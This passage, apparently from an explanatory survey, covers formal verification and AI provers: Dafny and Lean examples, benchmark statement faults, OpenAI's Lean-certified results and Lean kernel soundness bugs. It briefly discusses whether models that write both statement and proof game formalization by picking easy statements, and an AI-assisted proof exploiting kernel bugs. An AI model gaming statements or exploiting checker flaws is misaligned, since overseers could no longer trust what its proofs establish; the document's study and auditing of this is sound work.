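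A stack map supplies this conclusion in advance. Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format* specifies that each entry gives the expected types of the local variables and temporary values at one position in the code. The checker goes through the instructions once, working out the types as it goes, and at each entry it tests whether those types fit the stated ones. If the entry is wrong, the check fails. The entry at the top of a loop is a loop invariant about types, much like the one in Necula's list routine. Klein and Nipkow describe the scheme as an instance of proof-carrying code, and they used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove their version sound and complete.

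Stack maps were meant for small devices such as smart cards and phones, which lacked the memory and time for full inference. Oracle says they make files on those devices 5 to 15 percent larger. Java 6 brought them to desktop computers and servers in 2006, and compilers now add them automatically. They certify less than the packet filters' proofs did, because Java's types don't record that an index is smaller than an array's length, so Java still tests array bounds while the program runs.

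### From safe programs to correct ones

The safety policy for packet filters puts no condition on the result, so a filter that rejects every packet can carry a valid safety proof and still be useless. A program is fully correct if it does what its specification says, so proving full correctness requires a specification written for that particular task.

Dafny is a programming language that has room for such specifications. Here is a Dafny method that searches an array for a number:

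```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length && a[pos] != key
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The three "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method returns. The first requires the result to lie between 0 and the array's length. The second requires the key to occur at the result's position if the result is below the length, and the third requires that the key occur nowhere earlier. Together they make the method return the first position of the key, or the array's length if the key is absent. Without the third, a method that always returned the length would meet the specification.

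The two "invariant" lines are there for the proof and don't affect what the program computes. From them, Dafny derives obligations such as these:

- **Entry.** The invariants hold when the loop starts. At that point pos is 0, and there are no earlier elements to consider.
- **Preservation.** One more pass keeps them true. The loop continues only if a[pos] differs from the key, so after pos increases by 1, every element before it still differs from the key.
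- **Exit.** When the loop stops, the postconditions hold. Either pos has reached the length, or a[pos] equals the key, and the second invariant covers the earlier elements.
- **Safety and termination.** Every access to a[pos] stays within bounds, and the distance from pos to the end shrinks on each pass, so the loop must stop.

Dafny passes the obligations to an SMT solver, which extends the SAT solving of the previous section to arithmetic, arrays and similar theories. If we delete the second invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is still correct, because no remaining invariant states that the key is absent from the elements already searched. The author must supply the invariants as part of the certificate, and the solver has to find the rest of the proof.

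Verus similarly lets programmers write specifications and invariants beside ordinary code in Rust, a language popular for software that must be both fast and memory-safe. Lean instead uses one language for programs, specifications and proofs. An author can state a theorem about a search function and prove it step by step, usually by induction rather than with a loop invariant. Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, makes the final check of every proof. Users of Dafny and Verus must trust more software, since a bug in the solver or in the translation to it could let a false obligation through.

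Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, explains that more automation makes proofs quicker to write but restricts what they can express. Either way, writing proofs takes a lot of work. Tan reports that published projects often needed 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, which is why developers have mostly verified only critical parts such as cryptography and compilers.

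### How well do models write verified programs?

Language models could reduce that effort, and their scores have risen quickly. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train open Qwen models, with rewards based on a program checker's error reports. The models had up to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the main task, a model receives a specification and must write the code and the annotations the proof needs, such as loop invariants. It can run the checker, read the errors and try again. A separate audit rejects any submission that changes the specification or assumes what it should prove.

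The success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of textbook algorithms, data structures and small libraries in Dafny. It rose from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, which draws on real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects and has much longer specifications, with a median of 117 lines compared with 16 for DafnyBench.

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the model in SWE-Proof proves things about a separate program that captures the behaviour the project needs, not about the project's own code. When the models also had to change the project itself, their changes passed the project's withheld tests on 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6% before training.

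Results in Lean were lower. Tan built a system that splits a proof into smaller goals and retries the ones that fail. It raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the underlying model. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks on another benchmark, VERINA. Tan then made a harder test from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal. Early results on it were weak, so success on self-contained exercises did not carry over to a large existing codebase. The two studies' scores can't be compared directly because their models, languages and tasks all differ.

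### Production cryptography in Lean

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) verified code of that second kind, in parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero. These are used to produce cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a program correctly. A bug in this code can silently invalidate every proof the system issues.

One pipeline for verifying Rust code resembles proof-carrying code, with Lean in place of the host's checker. A tool, either Aeneas or Hax, first translates the Rust code into Lean. Engineers then write a specification or take one from a library of formal cryptography. People, Lean's built-in automation, and the AI provers Aristotle and Aleph search for proofs, and Lean's kernel checks any they find.

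Across eight targets, the closest match between code and mathematics concerns "folding", a step that replaces a polynomial f with one of about half the degree. Given a random number β, the code computes

(f(x) + f(−x) + β · (f(x) − f(−x)) / x) / 2

where all arithmetic is modulo a prime p. The first two terms keep the even part of f, and the last one adds β times the odd part. The Lean proof shows that the 13 arithmetic operations in the code never overflow, provided that p² fits in 64 bits and every input is smaller than p. It also shows that the result is the value the cryptographic library defines.

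This theorem covers only a rewritten function, though. Aeneas could not translate the production version, which works for many number types, so the engineers wrote a simpler one for 64-bit integers. They consider the two versions equivalent.

The AI provers' documented contribution was small. Another function decides how far to fold in each round by taking the smallest of up to three limits. The engineers stated six theorems about it, and in February 2026 Aleph proved two. One is that the result never exceeds the maximum allowed, and the other is that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. The second proof needed care because subtraction on unsigned machine integers fails if the answer would be negative. As printed, the second theorem covers only the case where no further input is waiting to join the process. The other four were still unproved when the report appeared in May.

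Klaus and colleagues don't report how many hours the work took or what it cost. They say it took substantially less effort than seL4, a verified operating-system core, or CompCert, a verified C compiler, each of which took many person-years. But those projects verified whole systems, while this one verified selected functions. Some of the effort went into dealing with incompatible tools, because the translators and libraries depended on different versions of Lean until their maintainers agreed on common ones. The translators could not handle calls to outside libraries, and the pipeline doesn't cover "unsafe" Rust, where the language's usual memory guarantees are switched off.

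Aristotle and Aleph did well on case distinctions, simple inequalities and routine steps around the translated code. People still had to find the loop invariants, choose the lemmas for the harder algebra and decide what to assume about outside components. The difficulty with invariants may not last, since many of the Dafny programs that Ma and colleagues' models completed a few months later required the models to supply invariants. However, those models were given their specifications, whereas people designed the specifications in the Rust project.

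## How does a proof assistant check a model's mathematics?

The kernel that checked the Rust proofs checks pure mathematics in the same way. Mathematicians who work in Lean share a library called Mathlib, and a model can use any theorem in it to prove something new. Mathlib had 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, according to a university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

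### One theorem, from statement to kernel

The first section relied on the fact that a number which divides two others also divides their difference. The same fact about sums makes a short theorem in Lean:

```
theorem divides_sum (d a b : Nat)
    (ha : d ∣ a) (hb : d ∣ b) : d ∣ a + b := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines, up to ":=", are the formal statement. The variables d, a and b are natural numbers. The name "ha" stands for the assumption that d divides a, and "hb" for the assumption that d divides b. The conclusion is that d divides a + b. Lean's library defines "d divides a" to mean that a = d · c for some number c.

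The other three lines are tactics, which are commands that simplify the current goal or finish it. The first tactic splits the assumption ha into a number m and the equation a = d · m, and the second does the same for b with a number n. The last tactic supplies m + n as the number the goal requires, which leaves the equation a + b = d · (m + n). The "rw" command rewrites a as d · m and b as d · n, then multiplies out the right side. This makes both sides identical, which finishes the goal.

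Lean doesn't take the tactics themselves as the proof. It runs them to build a proof term, a single expression in Lean's logic. In simplified form, with e for the proof of the last equation, the term is:

```
fun d a b ha hb =>
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, e⟩
```

In this logic, every statement is a type, like "integer" or "list" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The term above is a function that takes three numbers and proofs of the two assumptions, and returns a proof of the conclusion. That proof consists of the number m + n and the evidence e that this number works.

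The kernel is a type-checker that works out the type of each part of the term by fixed rules. Here it accepts the theorem after confirming that m + n is a natural number, that e proves exactly the equation a + b = d · (m + n), and that the whole function has the type given in the statement.

Suppose a model had written m * n instead of m + n. The rewriting would reach d · m + d · n = d · (m · n), which is false for most numbers, and the tactic would fail. Lean would report the failed tactic and the goal it had not proved, and the model could try again.

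An author can also leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean accepts this with a warning and records it as an extra axiom. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a finished proof should depend on none beyond the three that Mathlib uses. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

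### Why the search may be unreliable

Tactics have bugs, like other programs, and language models make many more mistakes than tactics do. Lean can use both despite their errors because it meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath proof-checking project in 1967. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it outputs complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. If that program is correct, errors in the search can prevent a proof from being found but cannot cause an invalid one to be accepted. The small LRAT checkers for SAT proofs follow the same principle.

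The size of Lean's kernel depends on what one counts. The lecture on auto-formalization gives a couple of thousand lines. On a Lean discussion forum, van Doorn (2025) guessed about 20,000 for the official code, but added that nobody had designed it to be as small as possible and that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean is blurred. He put two separate checkers, Lean4Lean and nanoda, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including some code for displaying results that a minimal checker could omit.

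Because Lean can export its proof terms to a file, anyone can write another checker for them. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, had 36 entries in late 2026, some of them variants of the same program. Their authors wrote them in languages as varied as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly. For Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, each one must check the whole library, which makes a file of 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines. Twenty-five entries accept it. The official kernel needs 33.7 minutes, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, needs 63 seconds. (The Arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, so that results from different computers are comparable.)

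Chris Bailey's program nanoda checks proofs almost twice as fast as the official kernel. Bailey said this is because it has only one job and can therefore use simpler data structures (Bailey and Breitner, 2026). The official kernel takes an average of about 7 milliseconds per theorem to check Mathlib, whose proofs took 772 contributors nine years to write.

### How AlphaProof learned from accepted proofs

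Because a proof assistant's check takes little compute, it can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, made this method famous at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school students.

Training needs a large supply of problems, and few existed in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate competition problems from English into Lean, on the order of a million according to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The problems didn't need solutions, because the kernel would check any proof. Many translations were wrong, but proving a mistranslated problem is still useful practice. Some mistranslated statements were false, so AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each one.

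For each goal, one part of the system proposed tactics and another estimated how far the goal was from a finished proof. Lean ran the tactics and returned either new goals or an error. A search procedure then decided which branch to extend. On the theorem above, the search might try a few tactics that fail before it takes the assumption ha apart. When the search found a complete proof, training made the system more likely to propose the tactics in it, and the improved system could then solve harder problems.

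For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the contest. It generated variants of the target problem, such as special cases, weaker claims and generalizations, and trained on the ones it could prove. If the target is a claim about every n, for instance, AlphaProof may be able to prove the case n = 2, which may need the same trick. According to the lecture, there were tens of millions of such variants.

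At the IMO, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only 5 of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the formal version of the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. However, AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

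Later provers kept the same reward but changed other parts of the method. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, splits a hard theorem into smaller lemmas. Goedel-Prover-V2, from August 2025, uses Lean's error messages to revise its proofs, which raised its score on a set of school-level and olympiad problems from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86. In January 2026, Aleph, one of the provers from the Rust project, solved 668 of 672.

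Such scores may not show how much computing was used. A prover may make thousands of attempts at each problem, but the kernel can check them all, so the user doesn't have to search through the failures for a proof that works, as they would with a thousand prose proofs from a model.

By late 2026 developers were testing provers on much harder material. The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* from lean-eval collects hard theorems, most of which have a published prose proof. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264 theorems solved, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025, and John Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional spheres have a non-standard notion of smoothness.

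A program called Comparator checks the entries. It needs a sandbox tool and Lean's exporter, and according to Reservoir's *Comparator* it can run nanoda as a second check after Lean's own kernel. It needs the sandbox because Lean is also a programming language, so a file that looks like a proof can contain commands that delete the user's files.

### From five weeks to one day

AI provers were soon producing new theorems too, and during 2026 the gap between the prose proof and the Lean proof shrank.

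In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. There was no Lean proof at first. OpenAI sent the argument privately to mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib, describes what came next in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean proof, but it assumed a number theory theorem whose proof runs to more than 100 pages. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the usual axioms. OpenAI's model Sol had written it in three weeks. The proof was 1.2 million lines long, compared with 2.3 million for Mathlib at the time.

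On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a 249-page document with ten results, each on a problem that had resisted progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's model found the arguments, people wrote them up as manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI released the prose and Lean versions together. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a review of the release by the technology company noze, found that the recorded working time was one week and that the main files contained no "sorry" and used only the three standard axioms.

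An index in the release lists twelve main theorems, so a reader who wants to know what OpenAI proved has to read twelve formal statements and any definitions they introduce. One of the shorter statements settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which says that a convex body in n dimensions has a volume of at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, that limit is 9/2. A reader has to check that "volume", "centre of mass" and "inside" have their usual meanings in the Lean version, but can skip the proof. OpenAI labelled the formalizations "agent-reviewed", so at the time of publication AI agents, rather than mathematicians, had reviewed them.

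Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture of 1991 concerns how waves focus. A wave can concentrate very sharply, but the conjecture implies that it does so only briefly and is much less concentrated at a typical moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. According to Yang Liang's report for DoNews (2026), OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the finished Lean version the next day. It put both online on 26 October, along with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

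Anyone relying on the Lean proof needs to read how its statement defines the wave, the measure of concentration and the average over time. The certificate doesn't give people an understanding of the argument, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to study the new results.

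The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges one may need to walk along to get from one corner to another. A cube, for example, has six faces and a diameter of 3. The conjecture was that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and the dimension. On 24 November OpenAI published a 57-page disproof with a Lean certificate. The disproof constructs polytopes whose diameter grows faster than every polynomial.

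The counterexample to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is too large to write down, so it can't serve as its own certificate the way the 978-byte colouring does. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she asked an AI model about the counterexample's size, and the model answered that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. The Lean proof is still finite because it reasons about the construction without carrying it out.

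Huiberts had not read the proof when she commented, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Nobody else seems to have read it through by then either. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 30 November that no human had yet verified the proof. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) mentions that Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar on the new results.

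A certificate covers only the theorem it states, and a paper may claim more. For example, OpenAI published six papers on 4 December about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard smooth sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which Lean did not check, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out.

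Many of OpenAI's results have no certificate. In early October the company released a large collection of manuscripts on GitHub. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues some of them, marks the results that have a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### What a formal proof costs

Before AI provers, formalizing a proof usually took much longer than writing it in prose. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, in an older estimate, put it at 40 hours of work per textbook page. At that rate, the 249 pages from August would have taken one person about five years, and probably longer, since research papers leave out more than textbooks do. Large teams could be quicker. In 2023 Terence Tao, Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta led an effort that formalized a new result in combinatorics in about three weeks.

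Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares the 40 hours per page with the 17 hours that OpenAI needed for the Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof, and concludes that the cost of formal proof has fallen by a factor of about 10,000. That estimate deserves little weight because the 40 hours are a person's working time, while the 17 hours are the running time of a computer system that may have used many processors in parallel. The fall in elapsed time is real, but it can't be converted directly into a fall in cost.

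OpenAI has given a cost only for the search, which used about $2,000 worth of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) to find the ten August results. That figure excludes training the model, work on the manuscripts and the formalization, so it doesn't show whether the Lean proofs cost less than the prose or many times more.

The length of a formal proof depends heavily on what Mathlib already contains. In July 2026 the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Buzzard that Sol had answered a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. The counterexample needed only 1,076 lines of Lean because Mathlib already had the definitions. The unit distance disproof was more than a thousand times longer, mostly because it had to build up a large part of number theory first. Buzzard found some of that code decent and some horrible,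 and anyone who wants to add it to a shared library has to clean it up.

The saving is much clearer for readers. Mathew first sent Buzzard a 12-page PDF about the Grothendieck counterexample. Buzzard replied that he did not read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean proof. Four hours later another model, Anthropic's Fable, had formalized everything. Buzzard scanned the file for dangerous commands, then spent less than five minutes confirming that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

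### Mathematicians who want Lean, and those who want prose

Buzzard turned to Lean in 2017 because he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. AI models have since made the problem worse by producing convincing pages faster than anyone can referee them. He describes having Fable and ChatGPT write an account of some standard theory, which he read without noticing anything wrong. A company's formalization tool then reported that one claim in it was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. The Leiden Declaration, which an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, includes among its concerns about AI that a proof can look convincing and contain an almost invisible error.

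William Thurston made the classic case for prose in a 1994 essay. He argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that a proof matters for the ideas it passes on. He also thought that mathematics is reliable more because people think hard about those ideas than because anyone checks formal steps. On this view, a million lines of Lean that nobody reads add very little to mathematics beyond the fact they prove. A mathematician writing in prose can also explain where an argument came from, which step is the hard one and what else the method might prove.

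Prose also used to have a practical advantage for models. At the 2025 IMO, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 with prose proofs that people graded, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems in Lean. A year later, models were producing both prose and Lean versions of research-level proofs, so the two camps now disagree mainly about which version of a new result to read first.

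How much of the proof a reader needs to understand seems to depend on what they want from the theorem. Huiberts needed only the statement of the Hirsch result to draw a consequence for the simplex method, a standard optimization algorithm that moves along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. If the shortest route between two corners can be longer than any polynomial, no version of the method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time. A reader who wants to adapt the construction, or to find a counterexample small enough to write down, will have to work through the 57 pages.

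## What can still be wrong when the check passes?

Huiberts believed the Hirsch result because it came with a Lean certificate. That inference is sound if the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, and if Lean rejects every invalid proof. Each assumption has failed in other cases. A verified program can also break in a part its proof doesn't cover.

### Proving the wrong statement

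Suppose a programmer wants a verified sorting method and asks only that the output be in order. Dafny accepts this:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The method always returns an empty list. An empty list is in order, so the proof goes through. If the programmer also requires the output to be as long as the input, a list of zeros passes. If the output must contain the same values as well, the method can still turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 2. The specification has to require that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, which takes one more line: `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`. (Training can teach a model to look for such gaps, as a later section discusses.)

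A formal statement can also be vacuous or mistranslated. It is vacuous if nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, "every whole number below 5 and above 7 is prime" is true because no such number exists, and "no whole number below 5 and above 7 is prime" is true for the same reason. A statement is mistranslated if it differs in meaning from the problem it is supposed to express. It may then be easier than the original, harder, or false.

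Lean's arithmetic is a common source of mistranslation because it gives a value even to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. As a result, (a − b) + b, which always equals a on paper, equals 3 in Lean when a and b are the natural numbers 2 and 3.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. They wrote programs that scanned 13 released versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates, and reported 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example that a problem divides without assuming the divisor isn't zero. In 398 cases the programs established the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement. Half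 of these were unproved assumptions in one collection, ProverBench, and a prover can cite such an assumption instead of proving anything.

One ProverBench problem concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, this equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, which has the solutions u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem as stated in words swaps u and x by mistake, and the Lean version also omits the definition of u. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the equation but make the conclusion 0 = 1, so no prover can solve the problem.

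An early version of a problem in another collection, CombiBench, was vacuous because its assumptions contradicted each other. It assumed that N was the smallest period of a pattern, so no smaller number could be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it counted as a period because shifting a pattern by zero places leaves it unchanged. A prover could therefore derive any conclusion from the assumptions without doing any combinatorics.

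Some departures from the original don't matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault a theorem about linear maps for omitting the assumption of finite dimension, which they consider necessary. But the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions if we assume the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses. Judging whether a translation is faithful takes some knowledge of the subject.

Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 problems with mechanically proven faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the statements were corrected by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a collection of university exercises, many faults had made the problems easier, and the provers' scores fell when people repaired those faults.

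Research problems have the same weakness. In late 2025 Aristotle, one of the AI provers from the Rust project, proved the Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 without human help. The statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The Lean version of Problem 480 mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero.

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could deliberately choose a statement that is easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that they did this systematically. Both models date from 2025 and the problems were small, so the result may not hold for newer models or for research mathematics.

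### An audit of published proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) examined proofs that developers of AI provers had released. Its tool lists the axioms each proof depends on, searches for banned tactics, looks for a counterexample to the statement, and scores how well the Lean statement matches the problem stated in words.

They applied it to all the published output of three systems. For two of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, this came to 635 proofs for miniF2F, a set of school-level and olympiad problems. None contained a "sorry". All 438 from DeepSeek passed the strictest version of the axiom test, as did 186 of Kimina's 197. The other eleven used native_decide, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so anyone relying on them must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

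The statements did less well. The tool rated 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from miniF2F's test set as misaligned, meaning that the Lean version does not match the problem. A valid proof of a misaligned statement may not solve the intended problem. These mismatches are not evidence that DeepSeek's model cheated, because the problems came from the benchmark. The rating comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are, which is a crude test of mathematical meaning. The 15.2% figure is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in an earlier study, but the tool and the experts may have flagged different problems.

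The third system was Goedel-Prover-V2, whose developers reported the 90.4% score mentioned in the previous section. Yang and colleagues found that its "released proofs" for miniF2F were just the problem statements, each with a "sorry" in place of a proof. The score may well be right, but nobody can confirm it from that release.

### Two faults in a verified program

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, but the project also includes proofs about parts of the compression format.

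kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes setting a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, since it might have given up early on a program that it knew to be verified. It ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program vast numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two faults that the proofs didn't cover.

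One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A tiny archive with a huge recorded size could therefore crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The theorem about compressing and decompressing wouldn't have helped, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can create an archive without lean-zip.

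The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime's calculation of the size could overflow. The runtime would then reserve far too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. Every version of Lean until then had this fault. Proving more theorems about lean-zip could not have exposed it, because those theorems would all have depended on the assumption that the runtime works.

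The archive fault follows a pattern seen earlier in CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011, testers reported finding bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. The runtime fault is harder to guard against because it is in the trusted base of every Lean program.

Faults outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem, a few lines long, that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The kernel was working correctly, but the compiled version of a function for cutting up text did not match its definition in Lean's logic. Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

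### A reversed condition in a printed proof

OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 each have two proofs, one in prose and one in Lean. Later that month, an audit found a reversed condition in the prose proof about quantum parallel repetition.

The theorem is about games in which a referee asks two players one question each. The players can't communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles. Suppose they can win a game at most 90% of the time. If they play many copies at once, you would expect their chance of winning them all to shrink exponentially with the number of copies. This is hard to prove because the players see the questions for all the copies before they answer any, and can coordinate their answers across copies. According to the abstract of the printed document, OpenAI proves that the chance shrinks exponentially for every finite two-player game of this kind.

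Reversing the direction of a condition can break such a proof. In one common step, we pick copies of the game one at a time, so that the players win each new copy with probability at most 0.9, given that they have won all the copies picked before. After k picks, their chance of winning all of them is at most 0.9ᵏ. If the condition is "at least 0.9" instead, the product has no useful upper limit and the argument fails.

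The error in the text doesn't refute the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the text. The model wrote the Lean version after the manuscripts. Lean would have rejected a step that needed the condition to point the other way, so the formal proof must use the correct condition or take a different route. Perhaps the model fixed the step while formalizing it and nobody corrected the manuscript. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, but its announcement doesn't mention a line-by-line comparison of the two versions.

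Readers can easily transfer their confidence from the formal proof to the prose version. Quartz (2026) reported that every step of the ten formalized proofs was fully verified, but that applies to the Lean files, not to the 249-page document released with them. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker form of the repetition theorem in 2016, wrote *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* before he had studied the new proof. He presumes it is correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all", and adds that he will need time to digest it. The certificate gives him good reason to believe the theorem, but much less assurance about any particular line of the prose, and mathematicians build on the prose. For example, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (October 2026) cites the printed chapter.

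### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of a conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that should never have a proof and from which every other statement follows. The same trick could therefore also have proved the conjecture.

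In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers, who attribute the error to a missing type check. The kernel converts certain complicated datatype definitions into a simpler form, and this could remove part of a definition before the kernel had checked it. Lean's logic forbids what the proof did, but the kernel did not enforce that rule. Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, does make this check, so the fault could not arise in ordinary mathematical work, only when a program passed a definition straight to the kernel.

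Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the disproof exploited that unrelated bug too. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda, Chris Bailey's program, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's repair, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

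Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026 recommend that anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs update nanoda as well.

### More faults in the kernels

Others were already using AI models to search for bugs in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that a malicious program could exploit only by running in the same process as the kernel. A program running there could already deceive Lean in cruder ways. In August, the developers fixed several more soundness bugs and added checks where there were no known problems, according to Lean's notes on version 4.33.0.

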